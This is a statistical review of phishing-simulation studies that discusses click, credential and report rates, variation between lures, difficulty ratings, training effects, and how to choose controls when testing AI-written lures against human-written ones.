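Some recipients are away when the emails are sent. The company that Tóth and colleagues studied has a mandatory holiday period in July and August, and the researchers warn that exposure and response rates may be lower then. If the same share of people is away in both arms, the difference between the click rates shrinks but their ratio does not change. If the arms are sent in different months, those shares may differ, and the ratio can change too.

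Colleagues who warn each other are a harder problem, because the lure sent to one person can then affect whether another clicks. Tóth and colleagues divided the staff at random into 30 groups, partly so that people in the same department would be less likely to discuss the same test. The Dutch ministry experiment instead kept each office unit in one group, which makes the estimate less precise because colleagues tend to behave alike. If each office has *m* people and the correlation between two colleagues' clicks is *ρ*, the variance of the estimated click rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With offices of 20 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, so 1,000 people provide about as much information as 725 independent ones.

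A warning can also reduce clicks on one lure more than on the other. If 1,000 people receive the same generic email, the first person to recognise it as phishing can describe it to the whole office. Personalised emails all differ, so a warning about one may not help anyone recognise the next. This could explain some of the advantage of AI-written spear phishing over generic phishing. A real attacker would benefit in the same way, but the size of the advantage depends on how many colleagues receive the generic lure and how much they talk to each other.

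Sending lures at random times lets the analyst check whether word is spreading. If it is, people who receive a lure late in the campaign will click less than those who receive it early, and the analyst can see whether the fall is steeper in one arm. The security team can also reduce late clicks by warning everyone or deleting the emails after the first report, so it has to know enough to leave the campaign running without giving it away. Sometimes the campaign has to stop anyway. Lain and colleagues note that their partner company cancelled a further lure, which imitated fraud in the chief executive's name, because it caused confusion.

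### What the filter would have stopped

The test emails are exempt from the filter, so the click rate measures how often people click once a lure has reached their inbox. A real phishing email has to get past the filter first. At the university studied by Bethany and colleagues, the filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934, about one for every twenty they caught.

Switching off the email filter for a campaign can hide an effect of AI. Suppose that 4% of people click on a lure that reaches their inbox, whether a human or an AI wrote it, but the filter stops half the copies of the human-written lure, because it resembles earlier attacks, and a tenth of the AI-written copies. If 1,000 copies of each were sent, the human-written lure would get 20 clicks and the AI-written one 36. With the filter off, each would get 40 clicks and the campaign would show no difference.

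In a separate test, Czybik and colleagues exposed the university's commercial filter to their emails, and it flagged only 1 of 3,949. That suggests the exemption changed little in their case, at least for new emails from a new sender. The researchers add that a filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names once their pattern was known, so the result may not hold for an attacker who keeps using the same names.

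Filters also put warnings on suspicious emails that they let through, and emails exempted from filtering may arrive without them. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups of nearly equal size, which saw no warning, a short one or a detailed one above the lures. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. Either warning removed roughly two-thirds of the clicks, a larger effect than many differences between lures. If a real attack would carry such a warning, a click rate measured without it will be far too high.

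### Clicks, passwords or reports

Entering a password is closer to harm than clicking. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, which meant submitting credentials or enabling macros in an attached file. Nobody checked whether the passwords were real. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, the share of clickers who entered data ranged from 19% to 52% depending on the lure, so no fixed rate converts clicks into stolen passwords. The AI-written job offer drew slightly more clicks than the human-written one (4.8% against 4.5% of emails sent) but slightly fewer data entries (0.9% against 1.2%), though chance could easily explain both gaps.

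A report is easier to interpret than the absence of a click, because anyone who reports the lure has certainly noticed it. Reports also protect other people by letting the security team remove the email from their inboxes. But some people click first and report afterwards, so Hydari and colleagues count "safe handling" only when someone reports without clicking. Reporting rates also depend heavily on the organisation. Lain and colleagues recorded 1.7 reports per click, after the company added a report button to its mail program and advertised it, while Hydari and colleagues recorded 0.45. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, guidance from a British research centre, adds that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report quickly, if at all.

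A 2026 analysis argues for using all three outcomes together. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as covering 2.47 million simulated attacks. That number comes from *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, published by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. Pistachio sent 2,473,158 simulations to 1,288 organisations in twelve months, but drew all its findings from the 648 organisations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the analysis of how behaviour changed over the year used 354,962 simulations, about 14% of the number sent.

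Clicks and password entries peaked around the sixth month. By the twelfth month, clicks had fallen 27% from the peak and password entries 41%. Users made 1.3 reports for every click at three months and 1.8 at twelve, which Pistachio describes as a shift towards vigilance. But reports also fell by 19% after the sixth month, so the ratio rose only because clicks fell faster. Pogorelec doesn't give a denominator for these falls, and users received a fifth fewer simulations at twelve months than at six (2.8 each instead of 3.5). If the falls are per user, fewer emails would explain the whole drop in reports and much of the drop in clicks. The figures for each stage also come from overlapping but different groups of people.

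Pistachio is right that a falling click rate may only mean that staff have learned the templates. That is a good reason not to judge a training programme by clicks alone, but a weaker objection to using clicks in a randomised comparison of two lures, where both arms have had the same training. Clicks are also more frequent than password entries, so they give a more precise answer. If a quarter of the clickers in the invented trial enter a password, the counts are 10 and 15, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A trial can record all three outcomes, but the researchers should choose the main one and its denominator before sending anything, because three outcomes and three denominators allow nine comparisons, and one of them may favour the AI by luck.

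## How far human-written click rates vary, and why

No single click rate suits every calculation about phishing. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a paper that models how AI might change attack and defence, uses 3% for ordinary phishing and 30% for spear phishing. If each email independently has a chance p of drawing a click, the chance that at least one of N emails draws a click is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 3%, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 46% chance of getting at least one click.

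That result depends heavily on the 3%. In the trial that Ho and colleagues analysed at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, the least successful lure drew clicks from 1.8% of its recipients and the most successful from 30.8%. At those rates, the chance of at least one click from 20 emails is 31% for the first and 99.9% for the second. The most successful lure was an email about holiday policy sent to almost 18,000 employees. It did as well as the model's spear phisher, though it wasn't spear phishing.

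### The same staff, different lures

The hospital system ran one campaign a month on 19,789 full-time employees for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one email per campaign and was randomly assigned to one of four sequences of lures. The sequences used ten lures in all.

| Lure, by type | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Password notice | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 12,720 | 1.9% |
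| Enrolment for staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Shared medical document | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

The two lures about accounts and passwords had the lowest click rates, perhaps because staff have seen so many of them. But the topic alone doesn't predict the rate. Ho and colleagues note that the emails on benefits enrolment and holiday policy had similar themes, yet one drew four times as many clicks as the other. Rates in the untrained control group ranged from 1.6% to 31.0%, so training cannot explain the spread.

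The average click rate over all these emails is 12.7%. Without the three most successful lures, the same hospital staff would have averaged 8.0%. An organisation's average click rate therefore depends on the lures used as well as on how careful its employees are.

Tóth and colleagues found an even wider range at 20 European subsidiaries. They sent more than 13,000 emails, based on 31 templates, to just over 1,300 employees during 2024. The success rate, which counted anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or submitted information, ranged from 0.0% to 36.0% and averaged 5.1%.

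Chance probably exaggerates that range. The 36.0% comes from a fake project-tracking notification sent to only two of the 30 staff groups, or roughly 80 people. One of the two lures that fooled nobody went to a single group of about 40 people, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Among the 17 lures sent to at least ten groups, rates still ranged from 0.6% to 10.8%. That 18-fold difference is similar to the one at the hospital system, where the highest rate was 17 times the lowest.

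Tóth and colleagues also tested which features of an email correlated with its success. Appeals to the wish to help, senders who seemed to be inside the company and personal details all correlated with more unsafe actions, while urgency and authority made no measurable difference. But no correlation exceeded 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, so these features reveal little about how well a lure will work. For example, two lures both seemed to come from inside the company and appealed to the wish to help, but a request for a quick approval succeeded 10.6% of the time and a general request for assistance 0.8%.

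Rates can also be far higher than any of these. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports an experiment on 1,350 students, 450 for each of three lures. An email claiming to be from the university's IT department drew clicks from 42% of recipients, one claiming to be from a payment company 45%, and one about a campus festival 78%. Even the lowest of these rates was higher than the rate for the best lure in either staff campaign.

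### Rating a lure's difficulty

If lures differ this much, a click rate is hard to interpret without some measure of how difficult the lure was to recognise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale for this purpose. The scale does not detect phishing. As *Profiler* (2022), a paper on detection, explains, it sorts emails already known to be phishing into levels of difficulty. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, applied it to 19 templates from a training company's library, in three steps:

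1. **Count the cues.** A cue is anything in the email that could alert a reader, such as a spelling mistake, a suspicious link, inconsistent formatting or a sender who doesn't look genuine. The fewer the cues, the harder the lure.
2. **Judge the fit.** The raters compare the topic, sender and content with the messages that these recipients normally get at work. NIST calls this premise alignment. The closer the fit, the harder the lure.
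3. **Combine the two.** Many cues and a poor fit make a lure easy, some cues and some fit make it medium, and few cues and a close fit make it hard.

An invented example is an email to hospital staff that seems to come from the personnel department and links to new rules on annual leave. The spelling and layout are good, so the only cues are a sender's address from outside the hospital and a link to an unfamiliar site. The fit is close, because personnel departments do send such notices and leave concerns nearly everyone. With few cues and a close fit, the lure is hard to detect. If the same email went to agency workers who get no paid leave from the hospital, the fit would be worse and the difficulty rating lower. A rating therefore describes a lure for a particular set of recipients, and raters at another workplace would have to rate it again.

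Judging the fit takes some knowledge of the workplace. In the study by Rozema and Davis, the raters were IT security staff at the American financial technology firm where the test took place. Two raters scored each template independently and discussed any disagreement, with a third rater if necessary. The firm then sent each of 12,511 employees one email, using a randomly assigned template.

| Rating | Emails | Clicked |
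|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% |

The scale put the three groups in the right order, and the hard lures drew about twice as many clicks as the easy ones. The rating was much less useful for predicting who would click. Rozema and Davis report an η² (eta squared) of 0.007, meaning the rating accounted for 0.7% of the variation in whether people clicked. Their analysis also included training. The rates and counts in the table alone give about 1.5%, which is still small.

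A low η² is normal when few people click, because someone who receives a hard lure still has an 85% chance of not clicking. In the invented trial with click rates of 4% and 6%, η² would be 0.2%, even though one lure gets 50% more clicks than the other. So the low figure is not a good reason to dismiss the scale.

The small number of templates is a better reason for caution. The statistical test counts each of the 12,511 employees as separate evidence, but the scale rated only 19 templates. One unusually attractive hard template could have raised the average click rate for all the hard ones. The result is convincing evidence that these hard templates drew more clicks than these easy ones, but weaker evidence that the scale would sort another 19 equally well. The scale is also coarse, with only three levels. The benefits and holiday emails at the hospital system might well have received the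 same rating, though their click rates were 7.6% and 30.8%.

Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain relevant to AI-written phishing, since a language model makes few of the grammatical mistakes that raters count as cues. If nearly every lure has few cues, the scale can distinguish them only by fit.

### Who receives the lure

To compare kinds of employees, researchers have to send them the same lures. Lain and colleagues could do this because everyone in their experiment received the same eight emails. The company works in logistics, finance, transport and IT, so its staff have very different jobs. The researchers divided them by how they use a computer:

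- office workers who use one all day for varied tasks;
- staff in branches and shops who mostly use a single sales program;
- people such as team leaders in the field, who have an email account but rarely need a computer.

Branch and shop staff clicked significantly more than field staff and office workers, who did not differ significantly from each other, so time spent at a computer did not predict click rates well. Lain and colleagues suggest that branch staff may have to deal with email more than field staff, which would make field staff more suspicious of any message. Branch and shop staff also reported the fewest test emails, at 7.6%, compared with 10.2% for field staff and 22% for office workers.

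Click rates also varied with age. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most, and those in their fifties clicked more than those in their twenties or those over sixty. Gender had no effect once the researchers took jobs into account. Most of the branch and shop staff were women, so without that adjustment a difference between occupations could have been mistaken for an effect of gender.

New employees can also raise a company's click rate. Tóth and colleagues report that, during hiring periods, recent recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for a lure. That makes a recruit at least three times as likely to fall for one as an established employee. Recruits may be less familiar with the company's real emails or may have had less training.

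Differences between organisations are much harder to interpret. The average click rate was 5.7% in the experiment by Lain and colleagues and 12.7% at the hospital system, but these averages don't show which workforce is more careful, because they also depend on which emails were sent and how clicks were counted. Two-thirds of the emails in the first experiment carried a warning, and the rate for the rest was about 10.1%. The hospital system's rate without its three most successful lures was 8.0%, which is lower than the first experiment's rate for emails without warnings. The first experiment also undercounted clicks, because three of its eight lures had an attachment instead of a link, and the company could only record people who enabled macros in the file, not everyone who opened it.

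### Training and season

Three of the studies randomly assigned staff to receive training or not, and their results differ on the direction of the effect. Lain and colleagues showed half of their participants a training page whenever they fell for a lure. That half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, or about 6.1% and 5.2% of emails. One possible explanation is that the page made participants feel safe, which 43% of the respondents who remembered it reported in a later questionnaire.

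At the hospital system, the trained groups' click rates averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between an employee's clicks and the time since their last annual security course. The effect may be small partly because few people read the material. Over half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits.

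Rozema and Davis trained most of their participants before sending the lures, some with lectures alone and some with exercises as well. The trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and the untrained staff 9.8%, but only 462 people were untrained because the firm needed nearly everyone to complete the annual course for regulatory reasons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points fewer clicks among trained staff to 3.5 points more, so a benefit like the one at the hospital system remains possible. There were signs that training helped more against hard lures than easy ones, which would narrow the gap between their click rates in a trained workforce, but the evidence comes from a small control group split three ways.

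The Dutch ministry experiment by Baillon and colleagues found larger effects, perhaps because everyone in the treatment groups received its advice and explanations. The hospital system and the company that Lain and colleagues studied trained only those who clicked, which can do little for people who have not yet clicked.

Tóth and colleagues credit mandatory training with roughly halving the success rate, from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Training may explain part of the drop, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. The lures also changed from month to month because nobody received the same template twice, so January's may have been more effective than December's.

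The same study shows the effect of season most clearly. The click rate fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 3.1% over the summer holidays, when about a quarter of the staff were on leave each week. Absence could explain the whole summer dip, so the staff still at work may have been no more careful than they were in autumn. If a quarter of the recipients are away and don't click, a rate of 4.2% becomes 3.15%, almost exactly the summer average.

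### Habit or stable differences between people

In an organisation that has run phishing tests for years, earlier campaigns may have affected how often staff click. Hydari and colleagues studied this using 192,840 test emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees between June 2016 and February 2020. The average click rate was 12.5%, and people who had clicked in one campaign were about twice as likely to click in the next.

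There are two possible explanations for repeat clicking. Clicking may be a habit that grows with practice, especially if the only consequence is a friendly training page. Or some people may have been more inclined to click from the start, because of their job or how they handle email, and the first click only reveals this. A workforce's click rate depends on its past phishing campaigns if habit is the cause, but more on who works there if the cause is stable differences between people.

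Comparing each person with their own average removes stable differences between people, but it introduces Nickell bias, which shrinks only when there are many observations per person. The average employee here received only ten emails, and the method gives the absurd result that a click makes the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely. Someone who clicks on one of ten emails by pure chance has clicked on none of the other nine, so their click rate after that click must be below their average.

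Hydari and colleagues therefore made two other adjustments. The first weights each observation so that clickers and non-clickers have similar histories of clicks, reports and emails up to that point. The second accounts for stable differences between people by adding facts that indicate how inclined they were to click from the start, especially whether they clicked on the first test email they received, along with their department and job status. All the estimates also account for which lure came next.

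| Adjustment | Rise in the chance of clicking next time, after a click |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Past record only | 9.8 points |
| Stable differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Both adjustments together remove less than one of them alone, probably because the two models differ in another way. The model behind the 1.4 also includes a term for each person's individual proneness, beyond what the recorded facts explain. Standard software cannot combine this term with the weights, so the model behind the 7.1 omits it, and some stable differences between people are probably still counted as habit. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the lower and upper bounds of the true effect.

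They also conclude that stable differences may account for 85–90% of the apparent habit, but that figure uses only the lower bound. At the upper bound, the adjustments remove 39% of the original 11.6 points. Stable differences clearly matter, but the study doesn't establish whether they explain most of the pattern or less than half.

Either way, the effect on the average click rate is small. If 12.5% of staff click in one campaign and each of those who clicked becomes 1.4 to 7.1 points more likely to click in the next, the overall rate rises by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Changing the lure can move it by 20 points or more. This calculation leaves out people who didn't click, who may have become warier after seeing the tests or hearing about them. The study did not estimate that effect.

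A campaign's click rate can also depend slightly on how much its lure resembles the previous one. The researchers recorded whether each email tried to persuade through authority, urgency, money, curiosity or an internal setting. In the model with both adjustments, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 4.1 points if the next lure shared none of these features with the last, and by 11.1 points if it used exactly the same ones.

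People who don't click on one lure may still click on a later one. At the hospital system, 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month, and 56% had by the end of the eighth. Hundreds of employees avoided seven lures and then clicked on the eighth.

### The published ranges side by side

The rates in the table below have different denominators, and they do not all count the same action. People also may not have written all the lures unaided. Lain and colleagues say human experts created theirs, and both that experiment and the campaigns Hydari and colleagues studied ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The other staff campaigns ran between 2023 and 2025, so treating their rates as human baselines assumes that nobody used a language model to prepare the templates.

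| Study | Population | Lures | Denominator | Lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 employees of one large company | 8 generic, 5 with links and 3 with attachments | Emails sent | Shown only as a graph of dangerous actions, without click rates | 5.7%; about 10.1% without warnings |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 employees of a US hospital system | 10 on workplace topics and a traffic violation | Emails to active staff | 1.8% to 30.8% | 12.7% |
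| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm | 19 from a training company | People who completed the study, one email each | 7.0% to 15.0%, for groups of lures by difficulty | 10.4% |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 employees of 20 European subsidiaries | 31, some personalised | Emails sent; counts any unsafe action | 0.0% to 36.0%; 0.6% to 10.8% for lures sent to at least ten groups | 5.1% |
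| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 employees of a US university | 17, one per campaign | Emails delivered | Not given by lure | 12.5% |
| *Phishing in an Academic Community* | 1,350 university students | 3, imitating a payment company, a campus festival and the IT department | Emails sent | 42% to 78%; 46% to 83% of opened emails | 55%; 59% of opened emails |

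## Choosing the control: a human arm in the same trial or a rate measured earlier

Click rates for human-written lures vary so much that the choice of control can determine a trial's apparent result. Researchers testing an AI-written lure can use a concurrent control, where they randomly assign some of the trial's participants to get a human-written lure at the same time. Or they can use a historical control, a click rate measured earlier or in another organisation. Medical researchers have debated this choice for half a century, and most of their arguments also apply to phishing.

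### What a borrowed rate saves and what it risks

Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues (2020) give several reasons for using historical controls in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials*. Such controls make a trial cheaper, reduce the number of patients it needs, and avoid assigning people with a deadly disease to a control arm that offers no credible treatment. The first two reasons apply directly to phishing tests. If the invented trial replaced its human arm with an old click rate of 4%, 1,000 fewer people would receive a deceptive email, about 40 fewer would learn that they had fallen for one, and nobody would have to write a human lure.

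Dropping the human arm has less ethical benefit than it seems when the employer tests its staff anyway. At Braunschweig, it would only have changed which generic lure the people in that arm got. The ethical argument for dropping the arm is stronger for a campaign run only for research.

The main risk of using an earlier rate is that anything else that changed between the two measurements will look like an effect of AI. In medicine, this usually makes the new treatment look better than it is. The statistician Altman cites a comparison by Sacks and colleagues of trials that tested the same treatments with either randomised or historical controls. The trials with historical controls consistently gave more optimistic results. One of the reasons Ghadessi and colleagues suggest is that medical care improves, so patients in old records did worse than untreated patients would today.

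In phishing, a human click rate measured earlier can bias the comparison in either direction. If training makes staff warier every year, the old rate is too high for today's staff, and a new AI lure will look weaker than it is. An organisation could then conclude that AI phishing is nothing to worry about. But if the old rate came from a clumsy lure, the AI lure will look stronger than it is.

A large enough effect can overcome these doubts. According to Ghadessi and colleagues, drug regulators accept external controls only in exceptional cases, where the effect is dramatic, the usual course of the disease is highly predictable, the outcome is objective and the influence of other factors is well understood. A click is fairly objective, but human click rates are not predictable. An AI lure with a 10% click rate would have 5.6 times the click rate of the least successful lure at the hospital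 system that Ho and colleagues studied, and a third of the click rate of the most successful one.

### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that historical controls should meet before a trial combines them with its own controls. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) lists all six. The table adapts them to phishing and applies them to two campaigns that the university in the Braunschweig trial ran in 2024.

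| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for phishing | The 2024 campaigns at Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| Same precisely defined treatment as the current control group | Same human-written lure, sent in the same way | Not met: similar password lures, but for other services |
| Recent study with the same entry requirements | Recent campaign with the same rules for who gets the lure | Partly met: recent, but each lure went to only one part of the staff |
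| Same methods of evaluation | Same definition of a click, denominator and cut-off date | Partly met: both use delivered emails, but the cut-off dates may differ |
| Comparable patient characteristics | Similar mix of jobs and email habits | Doubtful: the later generic lures went mostly to staff with no public profile |
| Same organisation and largely the same investigators | Same employer and campaign team | Largely met: same university and training programme |
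| No other reason to expect different results | No change in training, notice, filtering or season | Not met: staff have had more training since |

These campaigns are a better historical control than most. A rate from another employer does not meet the condition on organisation, and KnowBe4's "phish-prone percentage" also does not meet the condition on evaluation, because it counts more than clicks.

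The first condition, that the treatment be the same, is particularly hard to meet in phishing tests. A placebo stays the same from one trial to the next, but organisations keep changing their lures because staff learn to recognise them. Even if a test reuses an old lure, the result may differ because staff have seen it before. The result can also depend on the date. Masaryk University's *Phishing Campaign Report* (2024) describes a test that reused an imitation payslip notice on staff of one of the university's research institutes. It went out on the morning of the day the real notice was due, and almost 49% clicked, but the same message might have fooled far fewer people a week later.

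Medical trials sometimes come much closer to meeting the conditions. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* uses two consecutive Alzheimer's trials by the same research group, with the same design, control treatment and entry criteria. Even there, data from the earlier trial made the estimated effect only slightly more precise.

### The 2024 campaigns as a control

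One of the university's 2024 campaigns sent scientific staff a fake Outlook password reset, and 192 of 3,652 recipients clicked (5.3%). The other sent non-scientific staff a lure about a Webex password, and 182 of 2,607 clicked (7.0%). Czybik and colleagues list these results beside those of their own trial but don't use them as a control for AI. Their counts are enough to work out what would have happened if they had:

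- 2024 campaigns: (192 + 182) ÷ (3,652 + 2,607) = 374 ÷ 6,259 = 6.0%
- human-written generic lure in the later trial: 79 ÷ 1,918 = 4.1%
- AI-written generic lure in the later trial: 65 ÷ 1,735 = 3.7%

Dividing the AI rate by each control rate gives the two ratios. For *a* clicks out of *n* emails in one group and *b* out of *m* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that logarithm, with both ends converted back to ratios.

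| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI lure against the 2024 campaigns | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.81 |
| AI lure against the human lure in the same trial | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.25 |
| Human lure in the trial against the 2024 campaigns | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.87 |

With the 2024 campaigns as the control, AI seems to cut clicks by over a third, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With the concurrent control, there is no clear difference. The human-written lure also drew about a third fewer clicks than the 2024 campaigns (last row), and AI cannot have caused that. The ratio of AI clicks to 2024 clicks (0.63) is the ratio of human-written to 2024 (0.69) multiplied by the ratio of AI to human-written (0.91), so most of the apparent effect of AI is a difference between the 2024 campaigns and the trial.

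The misleading comparison also has the narrower interval because it draws on more emails. That interval covers only chance variation in who clicked, not the possibility that a different lure or year would have given another rate.

Several things could have lowered the later rates. The lures imitated different services. Staff in the later trial were briefed beforehand, which could have reduced clicks if staff in 2024 had less warning. Czybik and colleagues suggest that awareness may have improved, or that more people were on holiday or had inactive accounts. A change in the mix of scientific and non-scientific staff can't explain the whole fall, since both groups clicked more than 4.1% of the time in 2024. Each group got its own lure that year, so we can't tell whether the difference between their rates, 5.3% and 7.0%, came from the people or the emails.

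There is also a less obvious difference in who received the lures. The later trial reserved most of the staff with public information online for spear phishing, so they made up only 300 of the roughly 2,166 people in each generic arm. Those who did get a generic lure clicked 5.9% of the time (32 of 547 delivered emails), compared with 3.6% for staff without public information (112 of 3,106). In the trial as a whole, 55% of delivered emails went to people with public information. Giving the two groups those shares raises the AI-written lure's click rate:

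0.55 × 6.8% + 0.45 × 3.2% = 5.2%

If the 2024 campaigns reached a similar mix of people, the adjusted ratio of the AI click rate to the 2024 rate is 0.87, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.23, so the effect is no longer clear. The same adjustment raises the click rate for the human-written lure to 4.5%. That is still below the 2024 rate of 6.0%, but the interval for the ratio now runs from 0.54 to 1.06. Czybik and colleagues may be right that employees are getting better at spotting templated phishing, but the fall in clicks is weak evidence for it.

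The concurrent comparison needs no such correction, because the number of people with public information was nearly the same in both generic arms, as was the number without. But it compares only two emails, and they were about different subjects.

### Planning trials and checking for drift

Old click rates are useful for deciding how many people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs about

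*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If researchers at Braunschweig had wanted to detect an AI lure that drew 50% more clicks than the human one, they would have put about 1,200 people in each arm based on the 2024 rate of 6.0%. The human lure actually drew 4.1%, so they would have needed about 1,800. A wrong estimate of the human rate makes the trial too small or too large, but it doesn't bias the comparison.

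Past rates can also show when a concurrent control has gone wrong. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, recommend comparing randomised controls with earlier patients, because if the controls did much worse than expected, a significant benefit from the new treatment is probably a fluke. For phishing, the warning sign is a human lure that draws unusually few clicks. If similar lures normally get 4% to 7% and the human arm gets 1%, an AI lure that gets 3% may have tripled the rate only because two-thirds of the human emails went to junk folders. The human arm at Braunschweig was somewhat low at 4.1%, but not low enough to cause much suspicion.

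Changes in a workforce over time, known as drift, are harder to detect. The fall from 6.0% to 4.1% combines the effects of changes in the staff and changes in the lure. An organisation could separate these effects by sending the same human-written lure to a small random share of its staff in every campaign. If that lure's click rate fell from 6% to 4%, its wording could not be the reason.

A standard lure could also allow comparisons between trials in different places. Suppose one trial finds a 6% click rate for an AI lure and 4% for the standard lure. Another trial, with a newer model at another company, finds 9% and 8%. The newer model has the higher click rate, but its rate is only 1.13 times that of the standard lure, compared with 1.5 times for the older model. Dividing 1.13 by 1.5 gives 0.75, which suggests that the newer model did worse after adjusting for the difference between the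 companies. Medical statisticians use the same logic to compare drugs tested against the same placebo in different trials.

A link like this is imprecise because it combines the chance error of all four arms. With 1,000 people in each, the interval around 0.75 runs from 0.46 to 1.22. The link is also valid only if the standard lure suits both workplaces equally well. A fake parcel notice might get many clicks in an office that receives deliveries all day and few in one that receives none, and this would look like a difference between the models.

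People who have seen the standard lure may recognise it, so organisers should send it only to staff who haven't received it before and keep it out of training material. When the service it imitates disappears or too many people know the lure, the organisers can send the old standard and its replacement to random groups in the same campaign. They can then use the ratio of the two click rates to compare later results with earlier ones.

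### Giving a past rate partial weight

Researchers don't have to choose between ignoring old data and treating them as new. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of which click rates are plausible before the trial, and updates it with the results. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, explain the power prior, which gives each past result a weight *α*₀ between 0 and 1. For clicks, with *x* past clicks and *y* past non-clicks, the prior for the human click rate is

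Beta(*α*₀*x* + *c*, *α*₀*y* + *d*)

A Beta distribution describes belief about an unknown proportion, and its two numbers work like counts of clicks and non-clicks. The small numbers *c* and *d*, often 1 each, represent the analyst's belief before any data. With a weight of 0.1, the 374 clicks and 5,885 non-clicks from 2024 count as 37.4 and 588.5, so the old campaigns count as about 626 recipients. The analyst then adds the 79 clicks and 1,839 non-clicks from the concurrent human arm.

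The table shows the result for several weights. It omits *c* and *d*, which barely matter with this many emails, and its intervals are approximate.

| Weight on 2024 | Human click rate | AI rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.87 |

Once the weight given to the 2024 campaigns passes about a quarter, AI appears to reduce clicks. Even at a weight of 0.5, those campaigns affect the baseline more than the human arm does, because they were over three times its size.

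Bennett and colleagues point out that choosing the weight in advance is difficult. Other methods set it from the data, reducing it when the old and new controls disagree, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. The simplest, test-then-pool, uses none of the old data if the two control rates differ significantly and all of it otherwise. At Braunschweig it would discard the 2024 campaigns, since a gap as large as 6.0% against 4.1% would arise by chance only about once in 500 times. Other methods reduce the weight more gradually, and *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that they can differ substantially in how much they borrow.

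These checks are least able to detect a difference when the control arm is small, which is also when borrowing an earlier rate is most tempting. Suppose the university had saved effort by sending the human lure to only 200 people, and 8 had clicked. The rate would still be about 4%, but it would no longer differ significantly from the earlier 6.0%. The analyst would then pool the data and get a human rate of 5.9%, determined almost entirely by the earlier data. An AI lure that also drew 4% would seem to cut clicks by about a third.

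*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves a more general limit. For many common tests, borrowing past data can't improve the chance of detecting a real effect if researchers keep the false-positive rate at its usual limit. The past data are fixed before the trial begins, so any rule for using them is in effect a rule about the new data alone, and the best such rule is already known. In the paper's example, a trial of 40 children tests whether more than 20% respond to a treatment, and the trial succeeds if at least 13 do. If good results in adults persuaded the researchers to accept 12, they would detect a real benefit more often, but the false-positive rate would rise from 4.3% to almost 9%.

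Borrowing can still be worthwhile if the past rate is close to the true current one. Ghadessi and colleagues call this the "sweet spot", where power rises and false positives fall. But researchers can't know beforehand that the two rates are close, and for phishing it's rarely safe to assume they are.

Even a large archive of past campaigns is a weak control if every campaign used a different lure. An archive of one unchanged lure would be far more useful. The usual approach treats the old lures and the new one as random draws from the same population, so the more the old click rates vary, the less precisely they predict the next one. The ten lures at the hospital system went out in nearly 148,000 emails, and their click rates have a standard deviation of about 1.07 in log odds (the logarithm of clickers divided by non-clickers). With that much variation, the whole archive predicts the click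 rate of an eleventh lure about as precisely as sending that lure to ten people.

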